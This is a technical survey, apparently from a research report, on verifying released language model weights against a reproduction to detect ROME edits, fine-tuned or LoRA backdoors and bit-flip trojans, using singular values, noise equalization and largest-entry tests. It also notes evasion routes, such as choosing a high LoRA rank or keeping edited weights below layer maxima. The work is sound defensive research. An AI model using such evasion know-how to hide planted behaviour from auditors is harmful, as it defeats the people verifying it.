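After finding an outlier, the verifier can examine its two singular vectors. In a down projection, the left one is a direction in the running vector and the right one is a pattern of neurons. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates left vectors into words by taking the four strongest from each attention output matrix and each down projection and listing the tokens that correspond to each. It lists tokens for both signs of each vector, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Khilar instead reads the matrices on the input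 side of the MLP, following earlier work that could translate input-side matrices into tokens but not output-side ones. If the outlier comes from a ROME edit, multiplying its right vector by the covariance matrix C should recover the key of the edited subject.

### How far the recovered directions tilt

Noise also distorts the directions themselves. For a square matrix, the cosine between the edit's true direction and the one the verifier recovers is

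√(1 − nσ²/θ²)

above the threshold, and close to zero below it. The values for the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix are:

| Strength θ | Share of noise norm | Largest singular value | Cosine with true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.2% | 128 | 0 |
| 64 | 1.6% | 128 | 0 |
| 80 | 2.0% | 131 | 0.60 |
| 96 | 2.3% | 139 | 0.75 |
| 128 | 3.1% | 160 | 0.87 |
| 256 | 6.3% | 272 | 0.97 |

A verifier may therefore detect an edit but be unable to tell what it does. At a strength of 80, the outlier is clear in ideal noise, but 64% of the recovered direction's squared length is noise, which could easily hide the relevant words.

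When the matrix is rectangular, the singular vector on the shorter side is recovered more accurately. For an edit at twice the threshold in a Llama3-8B down projection, the cosine with the true vector is 0.91 for the left vector and 0.80 for the right. The left vector is the direction the edit writes into the running vector, which depends on the new answer, while the right vector depends on the subject. The new answer should therefore be easier to identify than the subject.

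### Below the threshold

An edit below the threshold still changes the distribution of D slightly, so the largest singular value doesn't settle the matter alone. El Alaoui and Jordan (2018), in *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model*, worked out how well any test can do. The best one compares how probable the observed matrix is with an edit of a given strength and without one. As the matrices grow, its false-alarm rate and its miss rate add up to

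erfc( ¼ √(−ln(1 − (θ/θ₀)⁴)) ),

where θ₀ is the threshold and erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows. The two error rates are equal. Guessing would give 50% for each. At half the threshold the best test has error rates of 46%, at three quarters 41%, and at nine tenths 36%.

*Detection problems in the spiked matrix models* (2023) describes a practical test that reaches this limit in Gaussian noise. The test adds up a suitable function of all the singular values and checks whether the total is closer to its average with an edit or without one. The tester must specify the strength of the suspected edit. If an editor changed five known layers, each at nine tenths of the threshold and with independent noise, combining the evidence from all five would reduce the error rates from 36% to about 21%, which is still far too high to support an accusation.

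The result also applies to an edit split across several directions. *On the detection of low rank matrices in the high-dimensional regime* (Chevreuil and Loubaton, 2018) proved for complex Gaussian noise that if an edit has any fixed number of directions, all below the threshold, no test becomes certain as the matrices grow. A test's errors can still be small, though. Ten directions of strength 63 would raise the squared norm of the 4,096-by-4,096 difference by almost seven times its standard deviation under ideal noise. But the norm itself would rise by only 0.12%, and the scale of honest noise varies by far more than that.

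These limits assume that the verifier knows nothing about the edit's directions, and they can change if the directions have a special structure. El Alaoui and Jordan's proof covers the whole range below the threshold only when the column's entries differ only in sign, and likewise for the row. For a symmetric version of the problem, *Fundamental limits of detection in the spiked Wigner model* (2018) shows that reliable detection doesn't always become possible at the point where an outlier appears. El Alaoui and Jordan note that some structured signals can be estimated even below the spectral threshold, but that this takes a lot of computation.

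For factual edits, the verifier can use prior knowledge more easily. The row of a ROME update depends only on the subject and on C, so the verifier can compute it for every name on a list of suspected subjects. Let v be one of these rows, scaled to length one. In ideal noise with σ = 1 and 4,096 rows, the squared length of Dv averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. If the list contains the edited subject, an edit of strength 22 adds 484 for that name, which is more than five standard deviations and enough to stand out among 10,000 names. Such an edit is only a third as strong as one that gives an outlier in the square matrix, and in a Llama3-8B down projection it is 0.3% of the noise. In practice, the computed row would only approximately match the true one, which would weaken the signal. The verifier would also have to compare each name with the others on the list, since the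 standard deviation of real noise isn't known.

### Uneven noise

The difference between two untrained models can be close to ideal noise. Altaf subtracted two random initializations of Qwen2.5-0.5B and compared the stable ranks of the differences with the formula for independent entries. For the 896-by-896 query and output matrices, the formula predicts 25.0% of full rank, and the measured values were 25.2% and 25.1%. For the down projections, it predicts 49.0%, and the measured value was 49.3%.

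Training probably makes the noise uneven. For example, neurons that seldom activate get small updates, so their weights may differ less between honest runs than those of busy neurons. Uneven noise can hide real directions and create false ones. Landa, Strino and colleagues (2026) demonstrate both errors with a simulation in *Blind Noise Equalization for Large Data Matrices under General Variance Profiles*. They planted ten strong and ten weak directions in a 1,000-by-2,000 matrix whose noise varied between blocks and was especially large in ten rows and ten columns. Measured in squared singular values, the edge of the bulk rose to more than three times its ideal position and hid the ten weak directions. Yet 31 values were above the edge, because the noisy rows and columns also produced outliers.

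The remedy is to multiply each row and column by a positive factor so that the average noise variance is the same in every row and column. Landa and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, under mild conditions, this restores the standard noise edge. Scaling by positive factors also leaves the edit's rank unchanged, and it may make the edit stronger relative to the noise. In the simulation, exactly 20 values were above the edge after scaling.

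A verifier with enough honest pairs can estimate the variance of each entry from them and find the factors by adjusting rows and columns in turn until the averages agree. Without honest pairs, the factors have to come from D itself, where a strong edit would distort simple row and column averages. The method of Landa and colleagues, called BRINE, avoids this by computing

gᵢ = η [(DDᵀ + η²I)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

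for each row i, with a small positive number η, and a similar quantity for each column. If the noise is even, gᵢ should have the same known value in every row. A row with a lower value is too noisy, so BRINE shrinks it, and it repeats the process until the values agree. A few strong directions hardly affect gᵢ, because the inverse gives them little weight. An earlier method, *The Dyson Equalizer* (2023), relies on a simpler pattern, in which each entry's variance is a row factor times a column factor.

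Both methods could miss an edit confined to a few rows or columns, since it looks just like a noisy row. BRINE's guarantees hold only if the signal's directions are spread over many entries, which is usually true of a ROME update but not of a localized trojan.

Landa and colleagues tested BRINE on 11 biological datasets, using more than 20 combinations of data and preprocessing, and the bulk came close to the Marchenko–Pastur law in all of them. They did not test it on neural-network weights. In further simulations, the fit remained good when the noise entries were weakly or moderately dependent, but became poor when they were strongly dependent. A verifier who still sees a poor fit after scaling should therefore suspect correlated noise and stop relying on the standard edge.

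### Correlated noise and honest outliers

Row and column factors can't remove correlations between entries, but the theory of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also covers noise with a different bulk. An edit of strength θ then produces an outlier at the position z that solves

[ (1/m) Σ z/(z² − sᵢ²) ] × [ (1/n) Σ z/(z² − sⱼ²) ] = 1/θ².

Here, s denotes the singular values of the noise. With m no larger than n, the first sum runs over all m singular values, and the second also includes n − m zeros. The left side decreases as z moves away from the bulk, so its value just above the edge gives the smallest θ that has a solution. A verifier can use the singular values of an honest difference to compute the threshold for that matrix.

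If no honest pair is available, *ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) can estimate a cut-off from D alone. The user sets an upper limit k on the number of planted directions. The procedure then discards the k largest singular values, replaces them with values extrapolated from the rest of the bulk, and calculates a cut-off for noise with that spectrum. In a 500-by-500 example with correlated noise and planted strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it kept the first three directions, which gave the smallest reconstruction error. Like Abro and Tahir's cut-off, it minimises that error and does not control false alarms. Donoho and colleagues say that parallel analysis, which simulates noise to see how large its singular values get, may be better for deciding whether a direction is significant. A verifier with honest pairs can do the same using real noise instead of simulated noise.

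These formulas assume that the noise has no outliers. If training adds strong directions that differ between honest runs, as simulations by Demir and Doğan suggest it may, the verifier needs a higher limit. In the 4,096-by-4,096 example, where the edge is at 128, honest outliers proportionally as far above the bulk as theirs (8 against 2.8) would be at about 360. An edit would need a strength of about 350 to exceed them, which is 5.5 times the ideal threshold.

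Comparing all the large singular values can recover some of that sensitivity. If honest differences of a matrix always have two outliers, the verifier should compare the third singular value of D with that of honest pairs. The edit of strength 128 would then produce a third singular value of about 160, whereas honest pairs have 128. This works only if the number of honest outliers is stable, and it may not be. In one Llama-3.2-3B matrix, Abro and Tahir found 30 singular values above their cut-off after ordinary fine-tuning. The difference between two such runs could have fewer than 30 outliers if the runs learned the same directions, or up to 60 if they did not.

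Correlation could also help the verifier. Under plain gradient descent, every update to a down projection is a combination of the keys in the training data, so honest noise should be weak in directions that keys rarely use. ROME's row, C⁻¹k, is weighted towards those directions, and AlphaEdit confines its changes almost entirely to them. A verifier could therefore project D onto these directions and look for an outlier there, where a weaker edit might be detectable. Current optimizers rescale each entry of the gradient separately, which blurs this pattern, and nobody seems to have measured how much of it remains in honest pairs.

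### When the reproduction used another seed

If the developer and the verifier started training from different random weights, the weight difference D contains the strong directions of two unrelated matrices. The threshold formula then fails, because an edit has to stand out from everything the two models learned as well as from a random bulk. After a full pretraining run, nearly the same problem arises even if the verifier uses the developer's seed.

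An experiment on backdoored models shows how much detection can depend on subtracting a closely related model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, take the strongest singular directions of the difference, and flag prompts that produce unusual activations along them. Detection was perfect on all five models with planted trojans. They then skipped the subtraction and used the singular directions of the fine-tuned weights. Detection remained perfect for two of the models. On another, the method flagged 6.7% of the prompts with the trigger and 9.7% of ordinary calibration prompts, so it was no better than guessing. They suspect that noise from the models' initialization was the main cause.

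For unrelated weights, subtraction can make the test less sensitive. It adds the reproduction's random bulk to that of the release, which raises σ and the threshold by a factor of √2. The verifier would do better to decompose the two matrices separately and check whether the release has a strong direction with no counterpart in the reproduction. This could reveal a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, but in Llama3-8B the edit would probably remain hidden among the directions that training produced.

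## What a fine-tuned backdoor leaves in the weights

Fine-tuning has no formula like ROME's, so the verifier has to learn what a fine-tuned backdoor looks like from measurements of trained models.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In practice, full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight. When Altaf fine-tuned two small models and kept their weights in 32-bit precision, at most about one attention or MLP weight in 100,000 ended at its original value. In an earlier round with 16-bit weights, rounding left 77% to 98% of them unchanged, so a mostly unchanged matrix doesn't show that someone edited a few weights by hand.

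LoRA changes a matrix only by adding the low-rank product BA. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 entries, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Once the developer merges the product into the weights, nearly every entry of the matrix may change, but the change has at most 16 nonzero singular values before rounding.

The developer chooses the rank of the update and which matrices it changes. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) worked with LoRA adapters (trained additions saved as separate files) with ranks from 8 to 2,048. A rank of 2,048 is half the full rank of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, so a verifier could no longer recognize the update by its low rank. Their adapters changed only the query and value matrices. In a 32-layer model with seven matrices per layer, such an adapter would change only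 64 of the 224 matrices, so it would help to test each type of matrix separately.

### A few strong directions and a long tail

Altaf subtracted the base weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B from a version fine-tuned on 10,000 instruction examples. The strongest direction in the difference held 4.2% of the squared norm, averaged over the 168 matrices, compared with 0.6% for pure noise. The rest was spread over many weaker directions, so reaching 90% of the squared norm took 54% of all directions, compared with 72% for noise. Counting directions alone therefore makes the update look almost full-rank.

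The 4.2% is an average over very different matrices. The strongest direction's share is one divided by the stable rank, so Altaf's stable ranks imply a share of roughly 12% in the key matrices (which have only 128 rows), 3.5% in the query matrices and 0.8% in the down projections. Even 0.8% is more than three times the share for noise in a matrix of that shape.

The training data had little effect on this shape in Qwen. Instruction examples, Wikipedia articles and Python code gave average stable ranks of 9.7%, 9.3% and 9.4% of full rank, compared with 43.6% for noise. Altaf also trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers, then repeated the training with the preferred answer swapped in a random half of the pairs, so that there was no net preference to learn. The stable ranks were 5.3% and 5.5%. The most concentrated update came from Wikipedia text with its words in random order,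 where a single direction accounted for 9% of the squared norm. None of these models had a backdoor, but if real and meaningless preferences leave the same shape, there is little reason to expect harmful training to leave a distinctive one.

Released models follow the same pattern. Altaf measured thirteen pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. In every pair, the average matrix had between 22 and 243 singular values larger than the largest one in random noise of the same total size.

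Abro and Tahir explain this shape by treating an update as a low-rank signal plus noise. Training reinforces changes that help with the task, and these build up in a few directions. Each small batch also changes the weights in ways that don't help, and these changes accumulate because nothing in training removes them. After their repair method deleted the weak directions, 14 fine-tuned models kept 97% of their accuracy on the task they were trained for. So most of what a model learns in fine-tuning is in the strong directions, and a backdoor probably is too.

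But two of Altaf's experiments suggest that the weak directions are not plain noise. In the first, Altaf gave the base version of Qwen3-0.6B an update with the same singular values as the real one but random directions. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to 5.8%. The real update also has a long tail of weak directions, yet it produced a working assistant. If that tail were random, it would probably have done serious damage. In the second, Altaf deleted weak directions that held 59% of the real update's squared norm, which lowered accuracy by about four points on 300 problems. So the tail seems to fit the model's structure and contribute a little. Reproduction noise after post-training comes partly from the same kind of residue, which is another reason to doubt that the entries of the noise are independent.

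### Two runs from one starting point

All of those measurements compare a trained model with its base model. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) instead compared two trained models, as a verifier does. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of one 32-billion-parameter model on programming problems. One copy was rewarded for passing small tests only, while the other also had to pass large tests, which slow programs fail. Because the rewards differed on purpose, the pair does not represent an honest reproduction. It is closer to the case where a developer used a looser reward than the one declared.

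The ten strongest directions of each layer's difference held 10% to 19% of the squared norm, compared with the roughly 1% they would hold in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of ideal noise. The difference was still far from low-rank, since even the strongest fifth of the directions held less than 80% of the squared norm in every type of matrix.

The layer profile was almost flat. Every layer from the third onwards had close to 1.56% of the squared norm, the share an even split across 64 layers would give, and the first two had clearly less. If honest noise is spread as evenly, the layer profile won't reveal a change like this one, and the verifier has to rely on the total norm and the singular values.

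The size of a layer's change is also a poor guide to where a trained behaviour sits, because some layers can matter much more than others even when the profile is flat. Zheng and colleagues built hybrid models from layers of both copies. Swapping eight middle layers, 12.5% of the network, produced about half of the shift between slow programs and wrong ones. The first 16 layers and the last 16 produced almost none of it, although they had changed about as much.

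### Looking for the backdoor among the strong directions

The prompt-flagging method of *Watch the Weights* tests whether backdoors lie in the strongest directions. It monitors the 20 strongest left singular vectors of each attention output matrix and each down projection, or 40 per layer. It uses ordinary conversations to set a normal range for each vector, then flags any later prompt that falls outside a range.

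Zhong and Raghunathan tried it on chat models that drop their safety rules when a trigger appears.

| How the backdoor got in | Triggered answers flagged |
|---|---|
| LoRA, five triggers | 100% for four triggers, 67% for the fifth |
| Full fine-tuning, three triggers | 99%, 73% and 56% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.8% |

The method flagged at most about 1% of ordinary conversations. At best, it stopped every attack with a false-positive rate below 1.2%. The low-scoring LoRA trigger used the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in normal conversations, and a rerun with other words did much better.

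The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is consistent with the spectra. A LoRA update has few directions, so the 20 strongest probably include the one that responds to the trigger. A full update has hundreds or thousands, and the backdoor can be among the weaker ones. A verifier who inspects only the few strongest directions could therefore miss a backdoor from full fine-tuning, even without reproduction noise.

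The method monitors a model in use and flags prompts. It doesn't classify models as clean or backdoored, and it can't flag anything until someone enters the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* avoids that limit by translating the weight difference into words. In 11 of 12 settings, the best of its weight-based methods placed a token naming the backdoor in its top ten. That method also subtracts the exact base model.

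### Screening adapters without running them

LoRA adapters are convenient for testing detection from weights alone, because an adapter file contains the exact weight change, with no noise. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) calibrated a detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The backdoor trigger was either the token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and it appeared in 1% to 5% of the training examples.

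For each of the four attention matrices in one late layer, the detector computes five numbers:

- the largest singular value
- the norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when extreme entries are common

A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines the resulting 20 numbers. For each base model, it correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new backdoored ones, but 50 clean adapters are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 6% of clean adapters would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 50 right.

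Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also tested each measure alone. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random backdoored adapter above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The norm scored between 0.57 and 0.61, and the largest singular value between 0.62 and 0.65. The largest singular value's share of the sum scored 0.75 to 0.83, and kurtosis scored 0.79 to 0.98. The update's shape was therefore a much better sign of a backdoor than its size, which was only slightly better than guessing. The most informative measure was different for each base model.

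These detectors learn from examples, so they may not work on other adapters. Pitzalis and colleagues tested an earlier version of this detector on PADBench, a library of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters that *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced. On attacks absent from its training set, its average AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance. It did little better on attacks it had trained on, scoring 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the four, so the unfamiliar attacks were not the main problem. The five numbers it used from one layer had separated clean from backdoored adapters in another collection, but they failed to do so in PADBench.

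Their own detector, Z-PEFT, computes the singular values separately for every attention head in every layer, which shows where an update is concentrated. Trained on three attacks and tested on a fourth, it scored 0.94 on average, against 0.84 for PEFTGuard, a detector that feeds the raw weight changes to a neural network and had a limited training budget in this test. Z-PEFT was almost perfect on the kinds of adapter it had trained on, but it scored only 0.64 on an attack in a set of instruction-following adapters. It scored 0.26 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that assigns different ranks to different matrices, when its training set contained none. A score that far below 0.5 means it mostly ranked the clean adapters as more suspicious than the backdoored ones.

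Altaf's results make this failure less surprising. If the shape of an update depends heavily on the training process, a detector can easily learn to recognise the process instead of the backdoor. Detection may also be harder in larger models. Khilar cites a study of poisoned adapters in which detection AUROC fell from 1.0 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents MIST, a method that checks updates to image classifiers for backdoors without needing examples of backdoors. Its "spectra" are histograms of the values inside each layer while the network processes clean images, not singular values. The defender repeats clean training and clean fine-tuning several times, measures how far the histograms move each time, and flags an update that moves them further than these clean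 runs can explain. Over four datasets and eight attacks, MIST's accuracy was 0.95 after one update and 0.89 after several.

MIST resembles measuring honest pairs, because the defender learns from repeated runs what honest change looks like. Pasini and colleagues chose histograms because individual neurons differ a lot between retrained networks, while the overall distribution in a layer is more stable. A verifier could use the same approach when the weight noise is too large for subtraction to be useful, but it would then no longer be comparing weights.

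### A malicious update or an unexplained one

Most of these studies examine a known update to determine whether it is malicious or which inputs trigger it. Every fine-tuned model differs from its base, and harmless updates have strong directions too, so a detector has to learn to distinguish harmful updates from harmless ones. A verifier with a reproduction can ask the simpler question of whether the release contains any change that the declared recipe does not explain.

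Checking whether the weight difference exceeds reproduction noise requires no examples of backdoors. It also works when a harmful update has the same shape as a harmless one. A detector that uses the spectrum could barely distinguish Altaf's real preference training from the swapped version, but if the developer had declared neither, the verifier would object to both. The check also catches some disguises. Zhong and Raghunathan concede that an attacker could defeat their method by shuffling the model's hidden dimensions, which preserves its behaviour but makes the subtraction meaningless. They add that the norm of the difference would expose the shuffle, which would be an enormous unexplained change to a verifier with little reproduction noise.

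The verifier's question gets easier as the reproduction cancels more of the declared update. Altaf found that the first post-training stage of OLMo 2 1B changed the weights by 9.8% of their norm. When Chang and colleagues repeated that stage, the noise was about 0.4%, so subtracting the reproduction removes about 95% of the change. The verifier therefore has to find a backdoor inside noise of 0.4%, rather than inside the full 9.8% update that an auditor with only the base model would have to search.

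The advantage reverses when pretraining is repeated, because the noise is 134% of the weights, or about 14 times the whole OLMo 2 update. If the developer also publishes the pretrained model, subtracting it leaves a far smaller difference to search than subtracting a full reproduction.

The argument also depends on how the backdoor got into the model. If the developer completes the declared run and then fine-tunes in secret, E is the entire extra update. If the developer mixes undisclosed examples into the declared run, most of the training is the same in the reproduction and cancels out. The remaining difference combines the effect of those examples with ordinary divergence, because any change to the data changes the course of training. None of these studies measures how large the examples' effect is. If the poisoned examples are in the published data, the reproduction also learns the backdoor,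 and the weight difference won't contain it.

None of the studies tests the verifier's question directly, because none subtracts a reproduction of the suspect model. Khilar comes closest by subtracting a clean fine-tune of the same base model from the suspect, but that difference also contains whatever the two runs learned differently from harmless data.

For every token in the vocabulary, Khilar takes the vector that represents the token at a given layer, multiplies it by the weight difference and measures the length of the result. A token that the training treated specially should give a long vector. Ranking tokens by this length is useless on its own because the ranking mostly reflects the base model. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same lengths for pairs of clean fine-tunes and measures how many standard deviations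 each token's length is above its average in those pairs. This correction needs only five clean models and a separate reference.

With that correction, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. The backdoor barely depends on the weights the method uses, since it still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar restored them all to their base values. But a verifier needs only evidence that somebody trained on an undisclosed trigger, and a by-product of that training is enough.

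The noise in this experiment was about as large as the update. Khilar's clean fine-tunes changed the weights by only 0.06% to 0.11% of their norm, and the backdoored models came from similar training. An auditor can therefore detect a fine-tuned backdoor in a noisy weight difference, at least in small models and when the auditor knows which directions to try and has clean runs for comparison.

### Which updates would stand out from the noise

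Published update sizes allow a rough estimate of whether an update would produce an outlier at each level of reproduction noise. An update produces an outlier if its strongest direction is above the detection threshold, so the estimate needs the strength of that direction as well as the size of the whole update.

OLMo 2 1B suits this calculation because measurements of both its update and its noise have been published. The stable rank of its first post-training update averages 8.0% of full rank, or about 164 for matrices whose short side is 2,048. The strongest direction therefore has about 1/√164, or 7.8%, of the update's norm. In ideal noise, the detection threshold for a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix is 1/√2,048, or 2.2%, of the noise norm. The update therefore produces an outlier once its norm reaches 2.2/7.8, or about 28%, of the noise norm.

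But the noise may well have strong directions of its own. Altaf measured how much the 16 strongest directions of two updates overlap, on a scale where 1 means they span the same space. Unrelated updates score 0.02 to 0.04. Two runs on the same kind of data, with different seeds and samples, scored 0.26 to 0.32 in Qwen and 0.34 to 0.51 in SmolLM2. Subtracting one such run from the other would therefore cancel only some of the strong directions. Runs on identical data probably overlap more, but nobody has published that measurement.

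The two OLMo 2 models that turned out to be unrelated give a better clue about repeated pretraining. The difference between their weights had a stable rank of 7.7% of full rank, almost the same as the 8.0% of the real update. Noise from repeated pretraining is close to the difference between two unrelated models, so it is probably about as concentrated as a fine-tuning update. If so, the noise has an equally strong direction of its own, and the update's strongest direction stands out only if the update is about as large as the noise.

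The table gives both estimates, with all sizes as percentages of the weight norm. The noise values are the distances Chang and colleagues measured, divided by the norm of about 3,500 estimated earlier for OLMo 2 1B. The pretraining value comes from their other 1-billion-parameter model.

| What the verifier repeats | Noise | Smallest visible update, ideal noise | Smallest visible update, concentrated noise |
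|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | 0 | Any | Any |
| Second post-training stage, same recipe | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| First post-training stage, same recipe | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| First post-training stage, new seed | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Pretraining | 134% | 38% | 134% |

An update of around 0.1%, like Khilar's, would stand out after a repeat of the short second stage. After a repeat of the first stage, it would be at the limit of detection even in ideal noise. The later post-training stages of OLMo 2 changed the weights by 0.3% and 0.4%. A secret update of that size would stand out from ideal noise from the first stage but would be roughly level with concentrated noise. Six of the seven instruction-tuned releases that Altaf measured differ from their base models by 6% to 13%, well above everything in the table except pretraining.

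Hardly any fine-tuning would stand out from the weight differences caused by repeating pretraining. In Altaf's collection, the only updates large enough to do so turned general models into specialists in mathematics or code. They changed the weights by 89% to 156%, and only the mathematics model is above the stricter limit. Teaching a model to respond to one trigger takes far less training than turning it into a specialist.

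These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. They are based on average stable ranks, and the strongest direction's share varied fifteenfold between types of matrix in Qwen. They also combine noise from one training run with updates from others, although noise probably grows with the amount of training. But a fully fine-tuned backdoor changes all 112 attention and MLP matrices in OLMo 2 1B, and the verifier needs a clear outlier in only one of them.

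For full fine-tuning, checking the shape of the weight difference also helps the verifier less than it did for a rank-one edit. In ideal noise, a test on the singular values can detect an update 28% the size of the noise, which raises the total norm by 4%. The total-norm test needed an edit 56% the size of the noise when norms from honest reproductions varied by 6%, so using the singular values only halves the smallest detectable edit. If the noise is as concentrated as the update, the singular values don't improve the limit, and the total norm is the better test.

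LoRA updates are easier to find. If a rank-16 update spreads its strength equally over its 16 directions, each has a quarter of the update's norm, and the update produces outliers in ideal noise once its norm reaches 9% of the noise norm. With noise at 0.4% of the weight norm, that is about 0.04% of the weight norm. Real adapters put more into their first direction, which lowers the limit. At rank 256, each direction in an equal spread has a sixteenth of the norm and the limit rises to 35%, so a developer who wants to hide a LoRA backdoor from this test has a reason to choose a high rank.

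## Finding changes confined to a few weights

A localized trojan's planted edit E is zero for nearly every weight, so the verifier can look for it by testing the entries of the weight difference D one at a time.

### How many weights change, and by how much

Most published examples of changes confined to a few weights come from research on bit flips, in which an attacker changes a running model by switching single bits in the computer's memory. Such a change never reaches the published file, so comparing files can't reveal it. But a developer could write the same change into the file before release, and the same weights would then differ by the same amounts.

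In an early example, *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) planted a trojan in ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million 8-bit weights, by changing weights only in the last layer. Changing 24 weights (84 bits) made the model assign 92% of images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92% to 82%. With 97 weights changed (413 bits), the trigger worked 93% of the time and accuracy on ordinary images was 89%. For comparison, the paper counts 5,120 changed weights for one older trojan and 11 million for another.

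Later attacks needed even fewer bit flips. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) reports a 95% success rate on ResNet-18 with 10 flipped bits. According to *BridgeHammer* (2026), flipping a single bit of a 32-bit weight is enough in some models.

In language models, the smallest published changes do general damage. *SBFA* (2025) cut accuracy to nearly zero by flipping one bit, and found such bits in many layers and types of matrix. In *BitHydra* (2025), flipping one to four bits made the model's output run to the maximum length on over 90% of prompts. Ordinary testing would catch both attacks. *FlipVLA* (2026) is closer to a trojan. After a limited number of bit flips, models that control robots failed 90% to 100% of the time when a trigger object was present, but their success rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points otherwise. The one-neuron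 backdoor in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* was larger, at 6,144 weights.

How far a weight moves depends on which bit changes. *ROBBIN* (2026) notes that one exponent or sign bit in a 32-bit weight can change it by orders of magnitude. The same is true of bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which developers usually store language models. For a weight of 0.02, the possibilities include:

| Bit flipped | New value | Size of the change |
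|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0201 | 0.00012 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.028 | 0.0078 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sign bit | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 7 × 10³⁶ | about 7 × 10³⁶ |

Rakin and colleagues changed on average about four of the eight bits in each weight they changed, roughly as many as would differ if the weight were replaced with an unrelated value. Their changes were therefore probably about as large as the weights.

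In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited weights directly, and their changes were spread more widely. They changed 3% to 10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer and typically one to three filters (small pattern detectors) in the first layer. They kept the new filter weights below the largest value already in the layer so that none would be an outlier in the released weights. A verifier with a close reproduction can still detect the edit. A weight that goes from 0.01 to 0.05 looks normal in a layer whose largest weight is 0.1, but it leaves an entry of 0.04 in D, where honest entries may be hundreds of times smaller.

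### The largest-entry test

The simplest test looks at the largest entry of D. If the noise consists of N independent entries from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the largest will be about

σ√(2 ln N).

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the largest change among 7 billion weights should be about 6.7σ. Flagging only changes larger than 7.1σ keeps the false-alarm rate for the whole model at 1%, so a single entry moved by 10σ stands out. A hundred such entries have a joint norm of √100 × 10σ = 100σ. The noise norm is σ√(7 × 10⁹), or about 84,000σ, so the edit's norm is 0.12% of the noise norm and raises the total norm by less than one part in a million.

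The size of a 10σ change in an actual weight depends on how much training the verifier repeated. For a typical weight of 0.02, noise of 0.4% of the weight norm, the estimate for repeating the first post-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, corresponds to σ = 0.00008. The change of 0.04 in the last example is then 500σ. After repeated pretraining, where the noise is 134% of the weight norm, σ is about 0.027 and the same change is 1.5σ. The limit of 7.1σ is then 0.19, more than nine times the typical weight, so a developer could replace many weights with ordinary-looking values without failing the test.

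### What heavy tails do to the limit

The 6.7σ figure depends on how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve, is one measure of this. The table gives the approximate size of the largest of 7 billion entries for three distributions with the same σ.

| Distribution of the noise | Kurtosis | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 3 | 6.7σ |
| Double exponential (Laplace) | 6 | 16σ |
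| Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 130σ |

No published work gives the distribution of individual weight differences for honest pairs. The closest measurement is in *ZipLLM* (2025), which subtracted Llama-3.1-8B from three of its fine-tuned versions and found small differences in a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. But the overall shape doesn't show how large the most extreme one-in-a-billion differences are, which is what matters for finding a change confined to a few weights.

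More is known about the weights themselves, though the studies disagree. *Extended critical regimes of deep neural networks* (2022) fitted heavy-tailed distributions to the entries of 699 matrices from ten pretrained networks. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) holds that the singular values of trained matrices are heavy-tailed but their entries are not. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) concluded that weights follow a bell curve, but only after filtering out some of the points. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) looked at the extremes separately and found isolated outliers in all eight language models it checked. Kurtosis within a model block was mostly between 4 and 10, but reached 257 in one model and 446 in another.

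These results are compatible if most weights roughly follow a bell curve and a few lie far outside it. A largest-entry test depends on those few outliers. Outliers from both runs probably appear in D when pretraining is repeated, but they should mostly cancel when only post-training is repeated, because both runs then start from the same outliers.

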